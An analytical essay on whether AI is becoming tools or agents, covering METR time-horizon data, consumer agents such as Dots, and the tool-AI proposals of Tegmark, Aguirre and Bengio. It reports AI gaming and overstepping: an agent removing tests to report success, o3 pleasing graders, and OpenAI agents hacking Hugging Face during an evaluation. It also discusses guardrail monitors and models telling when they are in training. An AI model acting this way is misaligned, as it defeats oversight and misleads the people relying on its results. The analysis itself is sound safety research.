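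In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. Cotra (2026) writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that on 14 January 2026 she forecast a horizon of about 24 hours for the end of the year, with a range of roughly 15 to 40. Less than two months later she called her software forecasts much too conservative, because METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a new, harder set of tasks.

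| Estimate | Model | Time horizon at 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Best public model | About 1 hour |
| January 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5 | About 5 hours |
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours |
| November 2026 | Best public models | Up to 27 hours |

Cotra's January forecast thus looks rather good after all, though METR changed the tasks in between, so the comparison is loose.

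The individual figures are uncertain. METR had few very long tasks when it tested Opus 4.6, and had often guessed how long people would need for them. The 95% confidence interval for its time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis without treating the human times as exact. A systematic error in those times as large as the variation between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. Counting people's failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%.

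The speed of progress is much more certain, because an error that affects every model equally hardly changes the trend. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in each of ErnestScribbler's variations. It could still be wrong if METR happened to give its harder tasks to stronger people, a possible bias that remains untested.

METR had earlier estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, calculated that they were by then growing about tenfold a year, or doubling every 3.6 months. It expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of spending on computing. Kinniment and colleagues still found the tenfold rate in November, so the slowdown had not begun by then, though it may still come.

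Even a horizon of 12 hours is far beyond autocomplete. The tasks require a model to run commands, read the results and try again without human help, which is almost exactly what AIs would be unable to do under Kokotajlo's second condition. His third condition is less clear, but this doesn't affect how the test is scored. Agents can keep notes between sessions, though in early 2026 *45 Thoughts About Agents* still called their memory systems primitive.

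The test that Kokotajlo passed was easier to meet than the claim he made alongside it, which was that AI was heading for "pretty much exactly" the agents that Yudkowsky's institute feared. Those agents had aims of their own, which a system doesn't need in order to finish a 27-hour task.

### How much work can an agent take over?

A time horizon is a weaker guide to ordinary jobs than its units suggest. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the tasks are self-contained and well specified, to be fair to both people and machines. The professionals METR hires for comparison have about five years of relevant experience on average, but they are new to each task. A two-hour task is therefore one that would take a new hire or a freelancer two hours, and somebody who knew the project well might need much less time. Most real work also depends on earlier conversations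 and on things nobody has written down.

A 50% success rate is also low for anyone who wants to stop checking the work. If β is 1, for illustration, a model with a 27-hour horizon succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take people just under seven hours, and 99% of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes. A person who gives it a day's work therefore still has to check the result. The user Karnofsky described read a proposal and decided whether to act on it, whereas the user of a coding agent more often decides whether to keep work the agent has already done.

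Models are also weaker where nobody can easily check the answer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, describes two of METR's tests of judgement. In one, models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. This is probably because reinforcement learning needs a score. Tests can show whether a program works, but it may take years to find out whether a new direction for research was a good one.

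This leaves people with a role somewhat like the one Karnofsky gave them, but for a different reason. He wanted a human to decide because that would be safer. In 2026 people keep some decisions because they still make them better than models do, and that reason will disappear if the models' judgement becomes as good. Kinniment and colleagues found that models were already improving on tasks that are hard to score.

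### Agents on sale

Until 2025, the best-known AI products answered questions. By late 2026, companies were competing to sell personal agents to the public. Meta released its agent, Muse, on 8 September 2026, and it reached the top of Apple's free app chart, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s Muse Rival Arrives Half-Baked* (2026). OpenAI presented its own, Dots, three weeks later, and voice commands failed during the live demonstration. The agents are always on, and each has its own computer in the cloud, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026).

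On 2 December, OpenAI opened Dots, which had required a $100 plan, to subscribers who pay $20 a month. Dots can browse the web, send emails and make purchases on their own initiative, depending on which accounts and services the user connects (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). They are plainly agents in Karnofsky's scheme, although users still give broad consent in advance when they choose which accounts to connect.

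This is good evidence for the pressure claim, since companies that already had very successful answering systems rushed to add agents while a rival was doing the same. But the pressure had limits, as OpenAI delayed a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns less than a day before presenting Dots, and the agents ran on the existing model.

Cost has also held agents back, which hardly came up in the debates of 2012 and 2016. A chatbot only needs to write as much as somebody wants to read, but an agent can do almost unlimited work that nobody looks at. *45 Thoughts About Agents* estimates that if 100 million office workers used agents as heavily as Anthropic's most expensive individual plan allows, they would pay $240 billion a year, and that making enough chips for them would take years. In November the head of ChatGPT's consumer business said that Dots was "compute-heavy" and that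 reaching a mass market would take a breakthrough in efficiency. A month later OpenAI announced that it had made enough progress. By OpenAI's own measure, its new GPT-6.2 Sol does the harder everyday tasks, such as finding and booking a class or ordering groceries, at about a seventh of GPT-6 Astra's cost.

Even without pressure from rivals, users also give up approving what agents do. Coding agents tend to keep asking for permission, and *45 Thoughts About Agents* treats this as a fault to work around. Experienced users tell the agent exactly what counts as success and give it a way to check its own work, often by using a second agent. The author once spent half an hour writing instructions for a job that would have taken a day or more by hand, then accepted the result without reviewing it. The author acknowledges that an agent is more useful if it can see more data and doesn't stop to ask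 about each small action, but that it can then do more harm, by accident or because a scammer has manipulated it.

The default claim is harder to judge than the pressure claim. Dots are a feature inside ChatGPT, which still answers questions, and only people on the $100 plan could use them for the first two months. Many users may still do little more than read answers. But Karnofsky's claim was about what people should expect AI development to produce, and the largest developers are now putting their effort into systems that act.

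### A novel by December 2025

Soares had argued that an AI able to finish long tasks would also, in a behavioural sense, want things. One of the replies, in November 2023, asked him for predictions that could test this theory, and offered a pair of its own. The first was that by 1 December 2025, AI would be able to write novels that win at least half the time against a random novel from a typical American bookshop. The judges would be people who did not know which book was which, or language models that agreed with human judges at least 70% of the time on similar tasks. The commenter gave this a probability of 70%. The second was that, if the first came true, AIs "basically as tool-like as GPT-4" could do it. The commenter gave that 85%, so the chance of both was

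0.70 × 0.85 = 0.595,

or about 60%.

The commenter's writing task was a good test of Soares's theory because it came from his own examples of what AIs could not yet do. If a system no more goal-directed than GPT-4 had done it well, that would have cast serious doubt on the theory.

Nobody appears to have compared whole novels in this way by the deadline, so the first prediction was not tested, and neither was the second, which depended on it. The commenter had also predicted that by then somebody would have offered a new defence of the views of Soares's institute and that a range of people would still not have changed their minds. Yudkowsky and Soares did publish a book in September 2025, but a new defence was likely whether their views were right or wrong.

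The same comment included a looser expectation that most agency in practice would come from the scaffold's cycle of planning, criticising, executing and reviewing, rather than from the language model. This has held up less well, because although scaffolds still matter, developers have since trained the models themselves to carry out tasks.

### Why "tool-like" was hard to measure

The second prediction would have remained open even if the AI novelist had clearly won, because nobody had agreed what "tool-like" meant. The commenter admitted not knowing how to define it in a way Soares would accept. Another participant replied that the disagreement was almost entirely about the definition, and that finding one would take substantial scientific progress. This participant thought people face a similar puzzle with living and non-living matter when they ask why some things seem to steer towards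 a result and others just follow a path.

The commenter replied that Soares must have had some basis for saying that current models showed little sign of wanting anything, and that if people cannot recognise wanting when they see it, no evidence can change their minds. The commenter suggested asking a number of AI researchers to rate how much a system seemed to want things, and leaving the bet unresolved if their answers were unclear. This poll would have measured opinion, and many of those polled would have had a side in the dispute. It would still have been better than nothing, because both sides would have agreed in advance to accept the result.

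A third participant tried to supply the definition, calling a system as tool-like as possible if it meets two conditions. Nobody can usefully describe it as having unconditional preferences about the outside world, and a random sample of its behaviour has a negligible chance of turning up a powerful optimiser that resists correction. A calculator meets both conditions, but so does a rock, so the definition leaves out usefulness. The participant thought that most models that have only been through pretraining also meet them, that agents trained on rare and distant rewards do not, and that chatbots trained on human ratings come close enough to feel like tools.

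The definition also shows why people kept misunderstanding each other. Whether a system counts as a tool or an agent depends on how much of it one includes. A calculator is a tool, but it can be part of a larger machine that pursues a goal, and that machine is an agent. GPT-4 was a text predictor at its core, a polite assistant in ChatGPT and part of an agent in AutoGPT, so "as tool-like as GPT-4" could mean at least three different things. Dots raise the same difficulty. The underlying model may have no fixed preferences about anyone's inbox, but the complete service, with its accounts and cloud computer, certainly acts on inboxes.

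One could test for an "unconditional" aim, however, by changing what the user asks for and seeing whether any aim stays the same. OpenAI and Apollo Research did roughly this in their experiments on o3 for one possible aim, pleasing the grader.

### Acting for a user and wanting something

Few people seem to have discussed the 2012 dispute by name since 2023, but its vocabulary has come back in public argument. The historian Yuval Harari said on *The Daily Show* that AI "is not a tool, it is an agent", and that it could take power away from people. Margaryan (2025), in *AI is not an agent*, published by the Oxford Internet Institute, called this an erroneous but increasingly dominant way of thinking. One can usually tell whether a program is an agent in Karnofsky's sense by looking at what it is connected to. An agent in Harari's sense also makes its own decisions and may compete with people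 for power. Willison, who collects definitions of "agent", wrote in March 2026 that defining the word had frustrated AI researchers since at least the 1990s.

Dots show that a system can fit one meaning of "agent" without fitting the other. A Dot that orders groceries is an agent in Karnofsky's sense, but it is carrying out someone else's request. The critics of 2012 correctly predicted that people would build systems that act. They also feared that such systems would have purposes nobody gave them, and ordering groceries on request is not evidence that they do.

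*Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe* argues that agents built from language models will mostly keep to their users' purposes, which makes a catastrophe from loss of control significantly less likely. In its account, such an agent keeps its goal in a file written in ordinary language, and its beliefs and desires work much like a person's, so people can read the goal and predict what the agent will do. If the written goal were the only thing steering the agent, the critics would have been wrong about much of the danger, even though they were right that language models would become agents.

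Training can add aims that are not in the file. The agent that removed seven tests was working towards a report of success, while its user wanted working code. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that in July 2026 a large group of OpenAI agents went outside an evaluation and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, apparently mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored. Together with the results on o3, this is fairly strong evidence that some agents pursue a good score at the expense of what people asked for.

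Such an aim is already inconsistent with the promise that an AI will do only what its user intends. It is still narrower than the drive for power that Yudkowsky and Soares expect, because it depends on someone setting a task and on the AI believing that it is being scored. Such a system may do great damage during a test but nothing when it has no task.

In 2023, shminux complained that language models react to a stimulus and then go silent. Always-on agents such as OpenAI's Dots can act without waiting for a question, but they keep running because OpenAI built them to, so their activity alone doesn't show that they have a drive of their own. Stronger evidence would be agents that work for different people on unrelated jobs but use their spare time to pursue the same goal, one that none of their owners chose.

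## Who proposes tool AI now, and what do its critics answer?

The best-known proponents of tool AI are now Max Tegmark, Anthony Aguirre and Yoshua Bengio. Tegmark and Aguirre want governments to require it, while Bengio wants to change how AI systems learn. Unlike Karnofsky in 2012, none of them expects ordinary AI development to produce it. Their critics reply that a tool's answers can change the world if they are good enough, that users will turn any good predictor into an agent, and that agents will outsell tools. The proponents have partial answers to all three objections. Bengio answers the last by proposing to build agents too, around a predictor with no goals.

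### From a forecast to a policy

Karnofsky expected tool AI because almost all existing software could run as a tool, so nobody would need persuading. By contrast, Aguirre (2025) writes in *Keep the Future Human* that nearly everybody wants powerful, trustworthy tools, but that this is "not the trajectory we are actually on". In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) likewise describe companies racing to build general agents, and attribute the race to profit, national security and developers' wish to believe they are doing good.

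There would be no need to campaign for tool AI if it were going to be built anyway, so these proponents give up the default claim. They also accept most of the critics' claim about competitive pressure. Their case still depends on the possibility and safety claims, because requiring tools would be pointless if they could not do much or were no safer than agents.

The agents on sale in 2026 are strong evidence against the forecast that AI would take the form of tools, but they don't refute the proposal that companies stop selling agents. That policy could fail for other reasons, for instance if nobody can enforce it or if the systems it permits turn out to be dangerous.

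### Tegmark's safety standards

Tegmark is a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. In October 2024 he published an essay on LessWrong about what he called the "AGI entente delusion". The entente is a strategy that Dario Amodei had recently set out, in which a coalition of democracies gains a clear lead over its rivals in powerful AI. Tegmark objected that people are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it, so the winner of such a race would lose control of its AI as surely as the loser.

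Tegmark proposed that the United States and China each adopt binding safety standards for AI, much like those a drug must meet before a company can sell it. Developers could go ahead with any tool that passed. AGI could not pass until somebody worked out how to control it. He thought each government would do this out of self-interest, since neither wants to lose power to a machine. He thought both would then want other countries to follow.

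Tegmark defines a tool as an AI that people can control and that helps them achieve particular goals. His examples include self-driving cars, which are agents in Karnofsky's scheme because they steer without asking anyone. This definition makes his policy easier to accept, because the policy would not ban useful machines that act. It also makes regulators' job harder, because an inspector can see whether a program displays its answer or carries it out, but would need good tests to tell whether people can control it.

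The standards also depend on what governments believe. A government that thinks it can manage AGI will see a strict standard as giving up an advantage, and Tegmark's appeal to self-interest won't persuade it.

Tegmark also expected the first AGI to be a language model inside a larger system of software. A reader who shared his fear of a race with China saw some hope in this, because people can inspect the software around a model even if they can't understand the model itself. A monitor could check every program the AI tries to run and read everything it writes to long-term memory. The reader thought a superintelligence would probably still escape, but an AGI was unlikely to. Monitoring that software is still a sensible precaution, but the reader's view of AGI now looks optimistic, because the OpenAI agents that went outside an evaluation in July 2026 were far from superintelligent.

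### Aguirre's three properties

Aguirre, another physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, is more specific about what to avoid. He defines AGI as a system that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence, at or above the level of the most capable people. A tool can be extremely capable as long as people can control it and it does not combine all three. For example, a self-driving car is autonomous but narrow. A chatbot is general and may be very intelligent, but it acts only when a person prompts it, so it is the closest of Aguirre's tools to Karnofsky's idea of a tool.

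Autonomy is the easiest of the three to add, since anyone can write a program that runs a model in a loop. Officials would not need to detect autonomy to enforce Aguirre's main limits. He wants governments to measure the computation that companies use for AI and to set hard caps on it, both for training a system and for running it. The training cap would limit how powerful a system becomes, and the running cap would limit how fast it works. The chips could help enforce the caps, much as phones enforce their own security settings, and only a handful of companies make such chips.

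He would add strict liability for systems that combine all three properties, making developers pay for any harm even if they had been careful. Developers of more limited systems would have some protection from this liability. The most capable systems would also need guarantees of safety and controllability before anyone could develop or deploy them.

Users could still add a loop to a permitted model, but the resulting agent would have limited ability. However, the caps would also rule out a very large model that only answers questions, the kind of tool Karnofsky had in mind. And as developers learn to get more out of the same amount of computation, a fixed cap would allow increasingly capable agents.

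In a 2025 interview with the podcast network TWiT, Aguirre said that AI systems mostly "sit there until you ask them to do something". By September 2026 companies were selling personal agents that act without waiting to be asked. His policy would once have kept companies from adding autonomy to general systems, but now it would also have to remove autonomy from products that customers already pay for. Aguirre says the main thing missing is the political and social will to act.

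Like Karnofsky, Aguirre does not rule out more independent systems later, but he wants humanity as a whole to decide whether to build them, once it has the necessary science and institutions.

### How a Scientist AI would answer a question

Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks. He supports regulation, but his main proposal is a different training method. In his September 2026 post *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, he traced recent misbehaviour to the two usual stages of training. Pretraining teaches a model to imitate text by people who were pursuing goals. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for completing tasks and for pleasing its raters, who can be flattered or deceived.

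The 2025 paper by Bengio and colleagues treats dangerous agency as a combination of intelligence, goals and the means to affect the world. Their proposed "Scientist AI" would be intelligent but have no goals, and would affect the world only through the probabilities it reports. Its world model would generate causal theories and weigh them against the data, and its inference machine would use those theories to answer questions.

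If X is a question with its context, Y a possible answer and T a theory, the ideal answer is

P(Y | X) = Σ P(Y | X, T) × P(T | X),

where the sum covers all the theories and every probability also takes the data into account. Suppose two theories about a new drug survive the evidence. One has a weight of 0.7 and implies a 1% risk of liver damage, while the other has a weight of 0.3 and implies a 50% risk. The system should report

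0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.50 = 0.157,

or about 16%. A system that committed itself to the likelier theory would report 1%, which could be a disastrous mistake.

The Scientist AI that Bengio is trying to build is roughly the prediction function f from Karnofsky's 2011 program, without the search for the best action. The prediction function was the part of that program that worried Tallinn most.

Yudkowsky argued in 2021 that an AI scientist would need to plan experiments, which means searching for actions with particular effects. Bengio and colleagues would have their Scientist AI suggest the experiments whose results should most reduce its uncertainty about which theory is right, and people would carry them out. This only partly answers Yudkowsky, because the system still searches for actions with a particular effect, but that effect is knowledge and a person decides whether to go ahead. Bengio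 and colleagues recognise that such a search could favour dangerous experiments or tampering with the source of the data. They would exclude tampering from the question and use the Scientist AI itself to screen the proposals.

They also considered whether a theory might contain a hidden agent. The system halves a theory's weight for every extra bit needed to write the theory down, so ten bits of "agentic instructions" would reduce its weight by a factor of 1,024 unless they also helped explain the data. They say this danger needs more research.

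### Training that ignores consequences

In July 2026 Bengio's team published a formal argument that such a predictor would be safe. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, describe a process with three stages:

1. Software rewrites the training data. A sentence from a blog becomes a record that a certain author made a certain claim on a certain date. Only things like measurements, proofs and the results of computations appear as plain facts.
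2. The predictor learns to estimate how likely statements are to be true. When somebody has made a claim, it must consider the claim's truth as one possible explanation. For harder questions, a component called the Explainer suggests intermediate statements, and the predictor judges each of them on the way to its answer.
3. Ordinary code decides whether to release the answer. A guardrail estimates how much the release would raise the odds of a specified harm, and the code withholds the answer if the increase is too large.

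The rewriting is meant to avoid a weakness of base models, which continue a text in whatever character the text suggests. The intermediate statements are meant to provide some of the transparency that Karnofsky promised, because the user can read them and they contribute to the answer. But the authors accept that a network may also have beliefs it cannot put into words.

Their central rule, which they call consequence invariance, is that training may reward the predictor for explaining a fixed collection of data, but never for anything that happens because somebody reads its answers. The rule also bars developers from choosing between two versions by checking which one's forecasts came true after release, because a predictor that gained from accurate forecasts in use might learn to make the world more predictable.

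The authors then put a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R.

Here R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among all those with about the same training error, and C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. As an invented example, if one predictor in a billion is dangerous and training makes such predictors at most 1,000 times as common, the chance that training produces a dangerous one is no more than one in a million.

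The inequality does little more than multiply two numbers, so the argument depends on how large they are, and nobody has measured them for a real system. The authors expect R to be tiny because the harms they consider would require the predictor to underestimate danger in a coordinated way, usually over many questions. If a disaster needed 20 independent mistakes, each with a probability of one tenth, its probability would be 10⁻²⁰. But mistakes in a neural network need not be independent, because a single bad rule could produce all 20.

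C has to cover that possibility. The authors expect it to be small because their training never rewards such a rule. The o3 experiments give this some support but do not show that Bengio's method would prevent every such tendency. In them, o3's tendency to please its grader grew during the kind of training that his method forbids. The paper's argument also excludes deliberate misuse, honest mistakes and agents built on top of the predictor.

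### Can an honest answer steer the world?

Some critics say that an AI without goals can still be dangerous if people act on its answers. One LessWrong reader imagined asking the Scientist AI how to cure cancer. The answer might be completely honest and still lead to disaster, because one of its steps could be to build an agent to find the cure.

The proponents would rely on the guardrail to predict the harm and withhold the answer. This is better than Armstrong's 2012 example, in which the user had to spot the danger in a long list of small steps. But the guardrail must accurately predict the effects of plans that nobody has tried, where there is least evidence. In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues say their theorems do not settle whether the data contain enough information to recognise every hazard.

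Forecasts can also make themselves true. Suppose the system announces a probability p that a bank will fail, and g(p) is the probability that it fails after customers hear the announcement. The forecast is accurate if

p = g(p).

More than one value of p may satisfy this. If the system announces 5%, customers may stay calm and the bank will probably survive, but if it announces 90%, they may rush to withdraw their money and ruin the bank. Both forecasts would be accurate, and the choice between them would decide what happens to the bank.

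In 2025, Bengio and colleagues suggested asking the system what would happen in an imaginary world where nobody sees its answer. A critic on LessWrong objected that people want forecasts in order to use them, so the system would be describing a slightly different world from the one its users live in. The 2026 design instead lets the predictor estimate the effects of releasing each answer. If several forecasts would come true if released, the surrounding code picks one by explicit rules, such as preferring the safest. Somebody is still choosing between futures, but people can inspect the rules, whereas a choice made inside the model would be hidden.

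Bengio and colleagues anticipated in 2025 that users would add the loop themselves. Someone could keep asking what an agent would do to reach a goal, carry out each answer, and report the result in the next question, as Tallinn's "master" program would. Bengio and colleagues propose having the guardrail refuse dangerous requests and protecting the system against theft or misuse, but they stress that technical measures cannot solve the problem without laws and international treaties.

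On this point, Bengio's proposal needs regulation as much as Tegmark's does, because anyone with a complete copy of the system could remove the guardrail. If the training works, the resulting agent would pursue only its user's goal, with no hidden aim of its own. That would be a real gain in safety, but it would not stop a user who wanted to build a weapon.

### A tool for supervising agents

An honest predictor also has to compete with systems that do the work themselves. To address this, Bengio proposes offering the predictor to people who already use agents. It would estimate the probability that an agent's next action will cause harm and block the action if the risk is too high.

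Here, one machine proposes an action and another decides whether the risk is acceptable, a job that Karnofsky gave to people. A machine can check actions much faster than a person, which removes much of the delay that Gwern thought would drive people out of the loop. But people would then approve a general limit on risk instead of each action.

Bengio and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the guardrail must also be at least as capable as the agent it monitors, or the agent might find a way around it. A non-profit would therefore have to match the largest AI companies or persuade them to adopt its methods. In a May 2026 summary of an 80,000 Hours interview, Rob Wiblin mentions critics who doubt that the Scientist AI can arrive soon enough, or at a low enough cost, to match the leading systems.

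Bengio no longer presents the absence of agency as the sole aim of the Scientist AI. In his April 2025 talk *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution* (Bengio, 2025), he had already described AI without agency as the start of a possible path to safe agents. The following year, Wiblin told Bengio he had first understood the Scientist AI as something like a weather model, which predicts the weather without caring about it and takes no actions. Wiblin asked whether the design was more compatible with agency than people had appreciated, and Bengio said yes.

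In the same interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio said that building honesty into an AI would make it safe. If he is right, companies could have agents without the risk that worries him most, and they would have less reason to reject his approach. But an agent needs a goal and a means of acting, even if these are in the code around the predictor. The 2026 safety argument does not cover that larger system, which Bengio's organisation is still studying.

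### What LawZero has built

Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic donors. Goldman (2026) reported in Fortune in January that Bengio's new research had improved his outlook on AI safety "by a big margin".

Patriquin (2026) reported in *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* that LawZero had about 40 employees in July 2026 and had not decided on its eventual product. Its immediate aim was to build a guardrail that other companies could attach to their models. One of its executives said it might instead help companies such as the Canadian developer Cohere build LawZero's methods into their own systems, or perhaps one day offer a completely new model.

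LawZero's resources have grown quickly. On 27 July it announced that the chipmaker Nvidia had donated computing resources for training and testing core parts of the Scientist AI (LawZero, 2026). On 16 September Canada and Germany committed up to C$300 million (LawZero, 2026). The money will help pay for an office in Berlin and a partnership to provide computing power in Canada, Soltys (2026) reports in *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*.

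LawZero does not appear to have published results from a working Scientist AI by late 2026. The safety paper sets out what the data-rewriting software must do but does not provide a finished method for doing it. LawZero's plain-language summary, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), proposes experiments that could test the paper's assumptions. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, a November article that strongly supports the project, says LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

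LawZero has run experiments on other developers' models. In one, described on its research page, researchers blanked out some of a model's internal values or added random noise to them while it read a particular sentence, then asked it which sentence they had disturbed. Models from the Llama, Olmo and Qwen families, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, could easily identify the sentence, often without error. One Qwen model could also tell the two disturbances apart to some extent without being given examples. Developers have blanked out values in training and sometimes add noise when a model is in use, so LawZero discusses whether a model could tell from such signs that it is in training.

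A model that could do this might behave well only in training. This is another reason to worry about the usual way of building AI, but it does not test Bengio's alternative. LawZero has given the most detailed account so far of how to build something like Karnofsky's tool, and it has the money to try. No one knows yet whether the result would be honest, capable and affordable.

### Keeping control without a special design

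Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think people can stay in control without choosing between tools and agents. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published in April 2025, they compared AI to electricity and the internet. They expected AI to change the economy over decades, because organisations need time to adapt and high-risk uses require caution. They also distinguished a system's intelligence from its power, which depends on what people allow it to do.

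Their methods of control are mostly familiar from engineering and computer security. An organisation can give a program only the permissions it needs, monitor it, audit its work and fit automatic cut-offs. Narayanan and Kapoor expected more and more human work to consist of specifying and supervising what AI does. They also thought poorly controlled systems would often do badly in the market, because businesses lose money when a system makes serious mistakes.

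Narayanan and Kapoor's proposal is closer to Karnofsky's original optimism than the others, since it relies largely on what companies and customers already have reason to do. But it doesn't require AI to only display answers, so the arrival of agents does not refute it. Narayanan and Kapoor also reject the main premise of Tegmark's and Aguirre's policies, that AI is on course to become uncontrollable. They prefer helping society withstand accidents and misuse over limiting who may build powerful systems.

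The attack on Hugging Face challenges their view, because ordinary safeguards failed at a company with ample money and expertise. They could reply that cars and aircraft also became safer through accidents, as engineers and regulators learned what had gone wrong. This reply works if each accident is small enough to recover from and leaves people time to correct the cause before a more capable system arrives. Bengio, Tegmark and Aguirre all doubt that people will always have that time.
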